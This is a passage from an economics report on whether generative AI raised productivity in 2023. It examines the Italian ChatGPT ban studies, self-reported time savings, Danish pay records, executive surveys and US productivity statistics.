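| Everyone uses it | 12.0 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 percent of novices and 60 percent of veterans use it | 10.4 | 12.6 | 2.2 |

The average novice gains 0.4 reports (20% use the chatbot and gain 2 each), while the average veteran gains 0.6 (60% use it and gain 1 each), so the gap grows. Novices gain twice as much per user, so they keep up only if they are at least half as likely as veterans to use the chatbot.

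The same calculation gives a rough estimate for Denmark, where about 40 percent of the surveyed workers had used ChatGPT for work. If half of those surveyed were women, a 16-point difference between men and women would mean that about 48 percent of men and 32 percent of women had used it. Women would then have needed to gain one and a half times as much per user to benefit equally. None of the experiments described here suggests that they did, and Otis and colleagues found no difference between men and women in Kenya. Men in these occupations therefore probably gained more from ChatGPT than women in 2023.

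The difference in use by earnings was much smaller. If 43 percent of better-paid workers used ChatGPT, and 37 percent of otherwise similar workers earning half as much did, lower-paid users would need to gain only about a sixth more each for the two groups to benefit equally. Pay is an imperfect measure of skill, but in writing and customer support, the extra gains of less skilled workers were at least that large. Unequal use therefore probably did not cancel their advantage in such work.

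Workers new to an occupation used ChatGPT more than their experienced colleagues did, and in customer support and the company coding trials they also gained more from AI.

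## What happened when Italy lost access to ChatGPT in April 2023?

For four weeks in April 2023, people in Italy could use ChatGPT only by getting around a block. Estimates of the resulting loss in software developers' output range from no overall loss to about 6 percent, and two studies contradict each other on whether beginners did worse or better without the tool. Shares of Italian companies in industries exposed to AI also lagged, but share prices reflect investors' expectations rather than actual output.

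### A ban for privacy reasons

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an order against OpenAI over unlawful collection of personal data and the lack of an age check, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial Intelligence, Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI responded the same day by blocking internet addresses in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* set the terms for lifting the order. By April 30, OpenAI had to publish a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned on April 28.

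The ban is useful to economists because it was imposed on workers, who usually choose for themselves whether to use ChatGPT. The block applied to everyone in Italy on the same day, and the Garante's reasons for it were unrelated to how much ChatGPT helped people at work. It also came as a surprise. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found no earlier press article that pointed to a ban. Researchers can therefore compare changes in Italy with changes in other European countries, a method called difference-in-differences.

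Losing a tool is not the exact reverse of gaining one, though. A programmer who relies on ChatGPT may waste a day looking for a substitute, while someone who never had it would not. The ban also did not cover other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot.

### A 50 percent drop in two days

The first results came out while the ban was still in force. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed about 8,200 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. About 1,800 were in Italy and the rest were in Austria and France. Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that the Italian users' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

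"Output" here means releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to install. Among users who listed an organization on their profile, 2.4 percent published a release on an average day, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Italy had roughly 960 such users in the sample, so the widely cited 50 percent drop amounts to about a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a drop of about 9 percent to one of about 91 percent.

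Broader measures of the same people's activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organization. A team that delays a release from Monday to Wednesday also loses very little.

Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had spent the two days getting back into ChatGPT. Italian Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, was about 9 percent higher over the week. If this explanation is right, the drop reflects the disruption of losing access more than the help ChatGPT normally gave.

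### Better work without ChatGPT

A year later, the same researchers replaced that study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered over 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared the first four working days of the ban with the same days a week earlier. On an average day, about 23 percent of users did something productive, such as submitting code. The earlier drop no longer appeared, and the estimated effect of the ban on that share was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, with an interval from −0.9 to 2.1.

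The average combines different results for newer and older accounts. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 8 percent more likely to do something productive on a given day during the ban, and projects accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. Users with older accounts produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests), though that decline was only borderline significant. The newer users' gains held up better when Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for testing many outcomes.

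"The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI" found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after losing ChatGPT. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving these programmers faulty code that they couldn't recognize as faulty. They cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They add that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction. Either explanation would make programming unlike customer support and writing, where the weakest workers gained most from AI. But the paper judges experience by account age, which is a rough measure because a veteran programmer can open a new account.

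The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. The first study's 50 percent drop was in releases alone, which the second study counts as one of several productive actions. On broader measures, the first study found no significant drop either. The second study also grouped users by account age instead of by whether they listed an employer, which revealed the gains among newer users.

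### Four months of data

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They measured productivity as the total number of projects a developer started, code updates they made and changes they proposed to a project. During the ban, productivity fell by 6.4 percent in Italy relative to the other two countries (interval about 2 to 10 percent). Italian developers averaged about six such actions a week, so the typical loss was one action every two or three weeks.

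Among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, the drop was 15.2 percent. More experienced users showed no significant change.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 8,200 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban behind the main result | First 2 working days | First 4 working days | All 4 weeks |
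| Main measure | Any release that day | Any productive action that day | Number of actions per week |
| Overall effect of the ban | −50% | None detected | −6.4% |
| Effect on newer users | None detected | About +8% | −15.2% |

The cause of the disagreement remains unknown. Bonabi and colleagues attribute it to the short window of the 2024 study, which could miss effects that build up over weeks. But their own estimates show one of the largest drops, 7.9 percent, in the first week of the ban, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall loss. The way of counting doesn't explain the disagreement either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they counted actions instead of recording only whether there were any.

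The 6.4 percent estimate is also less certain than its confidence interval implies. Relative to the comparison group, Italian activity was 6 to 7 percent higher seven and eight weeks before the ban than in the last week before it. None of these early differences is statistically significant, but together they suggest that Italian activity was already declining relative to the comparison group. On average, the weekly estimates for the ban period are only about 4 percent lower than those for the four weeks before it.

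Activity picked up again after access returned on April 28, which suggests that losing ChatGPT caused the drop. The results for beginners fit this explanation less well, because a month after they regained access, their output was still about 8 percent below its level before the ban. Bonabi and colleagues interpret this as lasting disruption, but the same pattern would appear if something else, such as university exams, had been keeping these new Italian users busy since the spring.

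Their study also attributes a 9.6 percent increase in "knowledge sharing," such as reviewing other people's code, to ChatGPT. But knowledge sharing did not fall significantly during the ban, and afterwards it rose above its earlier level. That rise is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because developers already had access to it in February, before the ban.

### Workarounds, holidays and private code

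People who evaded the block make its effect look smaller than it was, since they count as having lost ChatGPT when they hadn't. To check for this, Bonabi and colleagues looked at the first week alone, assuming few people had set up a VPN by then, and got similar results. That assumption is doubtful, because searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day. But many employers forbid VPNs on office computers, so evasion was probably more common at home.

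Researchers disagree about whether rival chatbots were available in Italy during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote in 2024 that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible, but according to Bonabi and colleagues, neither had launched in Europe. For programmers, Copilot was a more likely substitute. If many had switched to it, output should have fallen less in the programming languages that Copilot supported well. It fell by 5.2 percent in those languages and 8.5 percent in the others. Bonabi and colleagues call these declines similar, and the difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction that switching would produce.

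Holidays in April complicate the comparison. Easter fell on April 9, so Kreitmeir and Raschky ended their analysis on the Thursday before. As a check, they repeated it for the week before Easter in 2022, when Italy had no ban, and found nothing similar. Bonabi and colleagues could not avoid the holidays, so they adjusted for the number of working days in each country. That doesn't account for people who take extra days off. The fourth week of the ban, which shows the other large drop, included Italy's Liberation Day on Tuesday, April 25, so people could take Monday off and have a four-day weekend. Portugal also has a holiday on April 25, but France doesn't.

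Counts of activity on GitHub are also a poor measure of value. One programmer may save a day's work as a single update while another saves it as ten, and a burst of updates can mean that the first attempt didn't work. Most commercial software doesn't appear in the public data. In the sample of Bonabi and colleagues, Italian users made almost as many contributions to private projects as to public ones, but the results leave out the private contributions.

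The choice of comparison countries seems to matter less, at least in the 2024 study, where leaving out Austria, France or Spain did not change the results. A more basic problem is that all these studies have thousands of users but only one ban. Their confidence intervals account for chance differences between developers, but not for anything else that affected Italy that month. Researchers have also used the ban to study other outcomes, including the volume of consumer reviews in Gu and Spann (2025), *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*. Testing more outcomes on a single event increases the number that will appear to respond by coincidence.

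### Shares and the analysts who follow them

Bertomeu and colleagues looked beyond programming, comparing 228 Italian listed companies with 228 others in Europe of similar size, profitability and industry. They treated the information sector and the professional, scientific and technical services sector as highly exposed to generative AI. During the ban, Italian firms in these sectors did about 9 percent worse than expected from the comparison. With other definitions of exposure, the gap was between 7 and 9 percent.

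Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023), a press release from the university of one of the researchers, presents this as harm to firms' productivity. But a share price is what investors will pay today for all the profits they expect a company to make in the future. Suppose a company is worth 20 times its yearly profit. If the ban had wiped out its entire profit for four weeks, the loss as a share of its value would have been:

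$$\frac{4}{52} \times \frac{1}{20} \approx 0.4 \text{ percent}$$

A 9 percent fall equals nearly two years of profit, more than any company could have lost from a month without ChatGPT. If the ban caused the fall, investors must have feared something longer, such as years of strict regulation. Bertomeu and colleagues also suggest this, because the shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT came back.

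Other causes are possible. Exposed firms elsewhere in Europe beat less exposed ones by 4.7 percent that month, so about half of the 9 percent comes from good news abroad that Italian firms did not share. The estimate also gives large companies more weight, so news about a few of them could change it. Bertomeu and colleagues ruled out the possibility that exposed firms just react more to bad news about Italy. When the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for the country in August 2022, these firms did no worse than others. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction to the ban.

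Their evidence on financial analysts is closer to a measure of work. During the ban, analysts in Italy became about 11 percent less likely to issue an earnings forecast than foreign analysts who covered the same Italian company, so news about the company can't explain the difference. The journal version, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, concentrates on this kind of evidence and doesn't mention the 9 percent figure in its abstract. It also reports that the effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted text, and that forecasts became less accurate. However, the working paper's sample was small, with 177 analysts, about a third of them in Italy.

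### A modest loss at most

The ban is good evidence that some Italians valued ChatGPT enough to go to some trouble to get it back, only four months after its release. It probably had no large effect on developers' total output in either direction. Output may have fallen by around 5 percent, or not at all. These figures are averages over everyone on GitHub, including people who had never opened ChatGPT. Nobody measured how many Italian developers relied on it that spring, but if half did, an average loss of 6.4 percent would mean a loss of about 13 percent for each user, roughly half the gain in the company trials of Copilot.

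Two large studies of the ban's effects on the same website disagree about whether beginners lost or gained, so randomized experiments remain the better guide to how ChatGPT affects them. No one measured what the ban did to work in Italian shops, factories, schools or government offices, so the evidence from the ban can't show whether ChatGPT's value had spread beyond people who write code or analyze companies.

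## Did time savings reach pay, working hours or company results?

People who use chatbots at work say they save about 3 to 5 percent of their hours. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in users' pay or hours in Danish payroll records two years after ChatGPT's launch, though they could not rule out an effect of up to about 2 percent. Around nine in ten executives in four countries reported that AI had no effect on their company's productivity over roughly the first three years after the launch. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2024 or later, when the tools were better and more people used them, so the gains in 2023 were probably smaller.

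### Hours that users say they save

*The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), a post by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the best-known US estimates of time saved. In November 2024, they asked people who had used generative AI for their job in the past week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. A third of users answered one hour or less, 26 percent two hours, 20 percent three hours and 21 percent four hours or more. The average saving was 5.4 percent of users' working time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

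AI saved 1.4 percent of all working hours, counting nonusers as saving no time. The share was 2.6 percent in information services and 0.6 percent in leisure, accommodation and other services. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a quarterly data series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, still gives an overall share of 1.4 percent for the end of 2024. By the spring of 2026, the overall share had reached 2.2 percent.

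People are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise, as METR's experiment and the first Copilot trial showed. The possible answers to the American question also start at less than one additional hour, so users whom the chatbot slowed down can't report it. The question also covers work that nobody would have done by hand. If a manager has a chatbot write a ten-page briefing that would have taken five hours by hand, but would have sent a three-line email without it, the manager could truthfully answer "more than four hours," although the company may have gained very little.

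Other errors make the savings look too small. The survey caps its answers, so someone who saved ten hours can only choose the top one. As the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025) points out, some workers use AI to do a better job rather than a quicker one. A survey of workers also misses tasks that a company has fully automated, because no one still does them and can report the time saved.

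Using a standard economic model, Bick and his co-authors converted the reported time savings into a potential gain of 1.1 percent in US productivity. This implies people are 33 percent more productive during the hours they use AI. The St. Louis Fed post describes the 33 percent figure as in line with several randomized experiments, but it is about twice the 17 percent average gain Coupé and Wu found. With their figure, the potential gain in US productivity would be nearer 0.6 percent.

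Surveys in other countries found smaller savings per user. In late 2024, Danish users in the 11 occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard studied reported saving an average of 2.8 percent of their hours. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the past week reported saving 3.8 percent of their hours, or 1.4 percent of hours across all workers. About half of the users saved little or no time, while a small group saved more than 20 percent.

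None of these surveys measured savings in 2023, so any total is a rough guess. If 15 percent of workers used ChatGPT for their jobs at the end of that year, as estimated for Denmark, and each saved between 2.8 and 5.4 percent of their hours, the total was 0.4 to 0.8 percent of all working hours. The lower end is more likely because most people had the free version of ChatGPT and many employers restricted its use. In the late-2024 survey, Danish users reported benefits that were 10 to 40 percent greater where employers encouraged chatbots.

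### Danish pay and hours

Denmark has unusually good records for checking whether saved time reached workers' pay. Its tax authorities compile monthly data on earnings, hours and occupation for every job in the country. Humlum and Vestergaard matched their survey respondents to these records, which ran through December 2024.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9 percent more than nonusers whose employers did not, and other users earned about 4 percent more than those nonusers. The comparisons were between people in the same occupation and accounted for age, sex and experience. But both groups of users had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed.

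Economists had a similar argument about computers. Krueger (1993) found that people who used a computer at work earned more, but DiNardo and Pischke (1997) found that the same was true of people who used pencils. Well-paid people tend to get new tools first, so a pay gap between users and nonusers doesn't show that the tool raised anyone's pay.

The pay difference disappeared when Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay since November 2022 instead of pay levels. Their estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages center on zero. The average estimates rule out effects above 2 percent, and the month-by-month estimates rule out effects above 3 percent. An earlier version of the study, with records through June 2024, ruled out effects above 1 percent, so 2 percent is the safer limit.

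Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable effect on pay, even among people who used chatbots every day or reported saving more than an hour a day. Early adopters are the most relevant group for 2023 because they were already using chatbots when the first survey went out that November. They had the most time to turn a gain into a raise, but their pay hadn't changed relative to nonusers' pay either. Workers' own reports matched the records, with 97.7 percent of users saying that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

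The results for single occupations are much less precise. None of the 11 occupations shows a significant effect, but the estimates in the earlier version could generally rule out only changes above 6 percent, so a 3 percent raise for journalists, for example, could easily have gone unnoticed.

The study should have detected a wage increase equal to the full 2.8 percent time saving, but it might have missed one half that size. The 2025 version by Humlum and Vestergaard estimates that only 3 to 7 percent of users' productivity gains reached their earnings. For someone who earns $4,000 a month and saves 2.8 percent of their time, that is a raise of about $3 to $8 a month.

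Pay generally lags behind productivity, but most of the Danish workers negotiate their pay every year, so many had two chances to ask for more by the end of 2024. Software developers and marketing professionals, who have flexible pay and reported larger time savings, did no better than teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements. Employers may also be unaware of the gain, especially if workers use chatbots on their own initiative. In that case, more time would not raise pay unless employers noticed the gain.

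Workers also chose whether to use chatbots, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster than nonusers' before ChatGPT, and the estimates behind the 2 percent limit subtract this earlier trend. Humlum and Vestergaard also used only the differences in use that came from employers' policies, which depend less on a worker's ambition, and again found no effect on earnings. Employers that encourage chatbots may also differ from those that don't, though a firm's age, size, productivity and other observable traits explain only 1.3 percent of the differences in encouragement within an occupation.

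Chatbots probably did not cause a pay change common to users and nonusers, which a comparison of the two groups would have missed. The 11 occupations' share of all Danish earnings and hours stayed at about 20 percent after ChatGPT's release, and 99.5 percent of nonusers said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

In the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard could not measure company revenue or productivity after ChatGPT's launch because the company accounts available to them ended in 2022. The pay records can't show whether companies gained either, since they would look the same if employers had kept the entire gain as profit.

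### New tasks and new occupations

Chatbots changed what some people worked on. Among Danish users whose employers promoted the tools, about 17 percent had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with about 8 percent of those whose employers had done nothing to promote them.

Around 42 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved producing something, such as ideas, drafts or analyses of data. Another 35 percent involved checking what AI had written or making sure its use was ethical and legal, and about a quarter involved fitting the tools into the workplace. Legal professionals, for example, described writing their organization's rules on AI. Much of this work is a burden of using chatbots rather than a benefit, although some of it, such as setting up a system or writing a policy, may not need repeating every year.

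Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard measured how many hours people worked in the occupation they held at the end of 2024. Between November 2022 and December 2024, these hours rose more for users than for nonusers. The difference was about 4 percent of a full-time job, equivalent to about four extra people in every 100 moving into their current occupation. An estimate that averages over 2024 and allows for earlier trends is 1.3 percent.

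The pattern was clearest in IT support and appeared to some extent among office clerks, but not among teachers or accountants, who need years of formal education. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people do jobs for which they lack some of the expertise. They acknowledge that it could also be the other way around, since people who have just started a new job may find a chatbot especially useful.

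The earnings of users who switched occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This is weak evidence that AI substantially raised their earnings, because most of the comparison group presumably stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation for better pay. A fairer comparison would be with nonusers who also switched. Moving to better-paid occupations accounts for about 3 of the 12 points.

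### Other work or a longer coffee break

Eighty-five percent of Danish users said they used the time they saved for other tasks, but Suh and Oh believe that workers in Korea took most of the gain as rest during the working day.

In separate questions, workers reported how AI had changed the hours they spent on each task and how much they now produced, with their output before AI set at 100. The correlation between time saved and extra output was practically zero (0.008), even though someone who saves 5 percent of their time and fills it with work at the usual pace should produce about 5 percent more.

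Their regression makes it possible to put a rough limit on pass-through. For each additional 1 percent of time saved, output rose by 0.000 percent, with a standard error of 0.162:

$$0.000 \pm 1.96 \times 0.162 \approx -0.32 \text{ to } 0.32$$

Taken at face value, no more than about a third of the saved time became output. But users guessed both numbers from memory, and random errors in guesses pull a correlation toward zero. The output answers look especially doubtful, because 36 percent of users said they produced less than before. Suh and Oh think that many were still learning to use the tools, though some may have misunderstood the question. The correlation also compares users only with each other, so it would be zero even if AI had raised everyone's output by the same amount.

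The evidence on rest is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The share of users' time spent resting at work rose by 1.3 percentage points. If users had been active for nine-tenths of the day, cutting that active time by 3.8 percent would have freed about 3.4 percent of the day. Rest therefore accounts for less than half of the reported saving, and the remainder might reflect shorter days or mistakes in people's answers.

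The Danish and Korean results conflict less than they seem to. Danish workers answered a direct question about what they did with the saved time, and few people like to admit to longer breaks. Suh and Oh instead calculated rest from workers' reports of their active hours. Workers who move to another task also don't necessarily produce more. Pass-through was probably well above zero and well below one, but neither survey can narrow the range much further.

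Workers still benefit when they spend the saved time resting. In Korea, workers who saved more time reported a larger increase in job satisfaction, even when their output had not changed. A company's accounts would not show this benefit, except perhaps if fewer people quit.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence. Its six-month experiment covered 7,137 office workers at 66 companies and randomly selected who received Microsoft's Copilot in the programs they already used for email, meetings and writing. About 80 percent of those who received it used it. In the second half of the experiment, these users spent two fewer hours on email each week and worked less outside regular hours.

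Two hours is 5 percent of a 40-hour week, close to what American users report. But Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the number or mix of tasks people did, or in their time in meetings. They did not measure productivity directly, so they can't say whether the work improved. The drop in work outside regular hours suggests that workers kept some of the saved time as free time.

Giving the tool to individuals may be one reason so little else changed. A person can answer email faster alone, but a meeting lasts as long as before if most people in it work as they did before. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if a whole company reorganized its work around the assistant. Its results probably apply more to 2024 than to 2023, because Microsoft did not put Copilot on general sale until November 2023.

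### What executives saw in their own companies

Executives can see results that workers can't, such as sales. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects over the previous three years (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026). That period began almost exactly when ChatGPT was released.

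| Country | No effect on productivity, percent of firms | No effect on employment, percent of firms | Average effect on employment, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 89 | −0.09 |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 89 | −0.14 |
| Germany | 91 | 95 | +0.07 |
| Australia | 79 | 81 | +0.32 |

On average, executives thought AI had raised productivity, measured as the volume of sales per employee, by 0.29 percent over the three years, or about 0.1 percent a year. In Britain the estimated gain was largest in information and communications, at 0.8 percent, and in professional and scientific firms, at 0.5 percent. Chatbot use was also high in these sectors from the start.

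The 0.29 percent figure is rough. Executives chose between no effect, a small effect (up to 5 percent) and a large effect (more than 5 percent), and Yotzov and colleagues counted small effects as 2.5 percent and large ones as 7.5 percent. An executive whose company had gained half a percent might well have answered "no impact," because nobody can distinguish a change that small from other changes in sales. If every company had gained half a percent and every executive had answered this way, the survey would have shown no gain.

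The question also covered robots, autonomous vehicles and older machine learning, so the effect of chatbots alone may have been smaller. The average covers three years in which the tools improved, so 2023 contributed less than a third of the gains unless they came unusually early. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, nearly five times the gain they had seen so far.

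For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 corporate executives and found gains in labor productivity, which were largest in finance and highly skilled services. They link the gains to innovation and higher demand rather than to investment in equipment. Most of the companies had done little more than buy subscriptions. Baslandze and colleagues describe a "productivity paradox," which they think reflects a delay before the benefits reach revenue.

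If they are right about the delay, measuring productivity by sales would miss some of the early gains, and the survey by Yotzov and colleagues would understate them. But executives who have paid for AI also have a reason to believe it works. Neither survey found companies that had clearly become much more productive in 2023.

### How large an effect could the studies have missed?

Some of the best-known findings of "no effect" on jobs rule out only a narrow range of possible effects. Several research groups have compared employment in occupations with high and low AI exposure since 2022, and most found no clear decline in the highly exposed ones. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how many jobs could have been lost without contradicting these results.

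In an extreme case used as a benchmark, employers cut employment by every hour that AI saves. American workers save about 0.36 hours per hour of generative AI use, so an occupation that did 10 percent of its work with AI would lose roughly 3.6 percent of its employment.

Meng and Chen repeated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, using the main US household survey of employment. The data could not rule out a loss of up to about 3.9 percent for such an occupation, so they are compatible with both no job losses and the extreme case. In a second comparison, the limit was about 4.5 percent. In a third, which covered 686 occupations, the margin of error would have to shrink by more than half to rule out the extreme case.

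These limits depend on strong assumptions, such as that time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. Meng and Chen also chose some of their methods after seeing the results. But an effect on jobs would be hard to detect under other assumptions and methods too. Workers used generative AI for only 4 to 6 percent of their hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, so even its largest plausible effect was small. They almost certainly used it less in 2023, so the same methods would have been even less likely to detect an effect then.

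The Danish results for whole workplaces have a similar weakness. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change relative to other workplaces, and Humlum and Vestergaard can exclude effects above 2 percent. But 47 percent of workers had used chatbots for their job where employers did not encourage it, compared with 83 percent where they did. If each user saved 2.8 percent of their hours, the additional time saved at the encouraging workplaces was only:

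$$(0.83 - 0.47) \times 2.8 \text{ percent} \approx 1.0 \text{ percent of hours}$$

Employers could have cut working hours by the full amount of time saved without Humlum and Vestergaard detecting it, or they could have used all of that time to produce more.

The Danish evidence on young workers is more precise. When employers encouraged chatbot use, the share of jobs held by early-career workers changed by at most a third of a percentage point. Meng and Chen calculate from this that job losses among young people can account for at most about 35 percent of the time saved. The calculation assumes that older workers kept their jobs and that people who use chatbots because their employer encouraged it save as much time as other users.

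In the United States, young workers in exposed occupations have clearly lost ground. Meng and Chen report that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 19 percent behind. The cause is still in dispute. The gap shrinks when researchers account for education, part of it predates generative AI, and similar gaps opened during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Early-career jobs also declined in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Even if AI caused some of the American decline, the drop is statistically detectable only from 2024 in estimates that adjust for changes affecting whole firms.

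## Did measured productivity rise in 2023, and was AI the cause?

US labor productivity rose 2.0 percent in 2023 after falling 1.5 percent in 2022, but AI was probably not the main cause. Under generous assumptions, chatbots added about 0.4 percentage points to growth that year, and the true figure was probably closer to 0.1. Retail and mining did more for the 2023 rebound than the industries that used AI most. The biggest change from 2022 was that businesses added working hours more slowly.

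### From 1.2 percent to 2.0 percent

The headline US productivity figure covers nonfarm businesses. In November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that their productivity grew 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. In 2023, output rose 3.1 percent and hours worked rose 1.0 percent. The next revision is due on December 8, 2026.

The first estimate for 2023 was much lower. In early 2024 BLS reported growth of 1.2 percent, and the figure then crept up for two years:

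| Date of estimate | Productivity growth in 2023, percent |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | 1.2 |
| March 2024 | 1.3 |
| November 2024 | 1.6 |
| January 2026 | 2.0 |
| March 2026 | 2.1 |
| November 2026 | 2.0 |

Productivity grew an average of 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The first estimate of growth in 2023, ChatGPT's first year, was below that average. The current estimate is half a point above it, just short of the 2.1 percent average since 1947.

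Most of the revision came from output, which grew half a point faster than first estimated, and the rest came from hours worked. In April 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported errors in its hours data that affected every productivity figure back to the start of 2019.

The official March 2024 release gave two figures for productivity growth in 2023 that could support opposite conclusions. Growth was 1.3 percent when the average for all four quarters was compared with the 2022 average, but 2.6 percent from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023. A weak start to the year lowered only the first figure, because the second leaves out the quarters in between. News reports tended to use the quarterly data, as in Bloomberg Law's *US Productivity Increases at Rapid Pace, Cementing 2023 Rebound* (2024).

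Single quarters are an even less reliable guide. According to BLS's *Sources and footnotes for tables*, the third estimate of a quarter's annualized growth differs from the first by between −1.1 and +1.4 percentage points about 80 percent of the time. When productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, The Productivity Institute warned in *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* that "one quarter does not a trend make." Growth for the whole of 2025 was less than half that rate.

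Revisions can also lower productivity estimates. In November 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of 2023 productivity growth in nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, from 1.4 percent to zero, while raising its estimate for all nonfarm businesses from 1.4 to 1.6 percent. By January 2026, the estimate for nonfinancial corporations was back up to 0.5 percent. Whatever lifted productivity in 2023 did not lift it much in these corporations, which included many of the buyers of AI tools.

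### Total factor productivity

BLS has also raised its estimate of 2023 growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which excludes the effect of extra equipment. Its first estimate for private nonfarm businesses was 0.7 percent (*Private nonfarm business total factor productivity increased 0.7 percent in 2023*, 2024), and its 2026 estimate is 1.6 percent (*Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, 2026).

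| Year | Labor productivity growth, percent | TFP growth, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The 2022 figure for labor productivity is from BLS's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), published that March.

TFP growth of 1.6 percent is high compared with the average of 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). But the timing doesn't fit well with AI as the cause. TFP grew fastest in 2023, when the fewest people used chatbots, and about half as fast in 2025, when far more people used much better ones. This doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, since something else may have held growth back in 2025, but it suggests that other forces affected TFP more than AI did.

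The two years 2022 and 2023 also look quite different when taken together. A fall of 1.5 percent followed by a rise of 2.0 percent leaves labor productivity only about 0.5 percent higher than in 2021:

$$(1 - 0.015) \times (1 + 0.020) \approx 1.005$$

The same calculation for TFP also gives a gain of about 0.5 percent over two years.

### Retail, mining and the industries that used AI

If chatbots caused the growth, it should have been strongest in the industries that used them. There is some sign of this. The table compares productivity growth in 2023, from BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2024), with the share of firms that told the Census Bureau they used any kind of AI. The shares are from the winter of 2023–24, except those for professional services and for hotels and restaurants, which are from the fall.

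| Industry | Firms using AI, percent | Labor productivity growth, percent | TFP growth, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 18.1 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Educational services | 9.1 | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Professional and technical services | 9.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Finance and insurance | 6.9 | 1.9 | −1.6 |
| Construction | 1.4 | 0.2 | −2.3 |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.2 | −0.7 | −1.8 |

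Labor productivity generally grew faster in industries where more firms used AI, but the two most impressive increases have other explanations. In the information industry, 3.7 of the 6.3 percentage points of growth came from more capital per hour of work. In education, 5.1 of the 6.4 points came from buying more outside services relative to hours worked. In late 2024, American workers in information services reported that AI saved 2.6 percent of all hours in their industry. Even if AI had already saved that much time in 2023, and all of it had become output, it would explain less than half of the industry's growth.

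The figures for professional and technical services make it harder to credit AI with productivity growth in 2023. These firms were among the heaviest users of AI, but their TFP grew 1.5 percent that year, slower than their average of 2.7 percent a year between 2019 and 2023.

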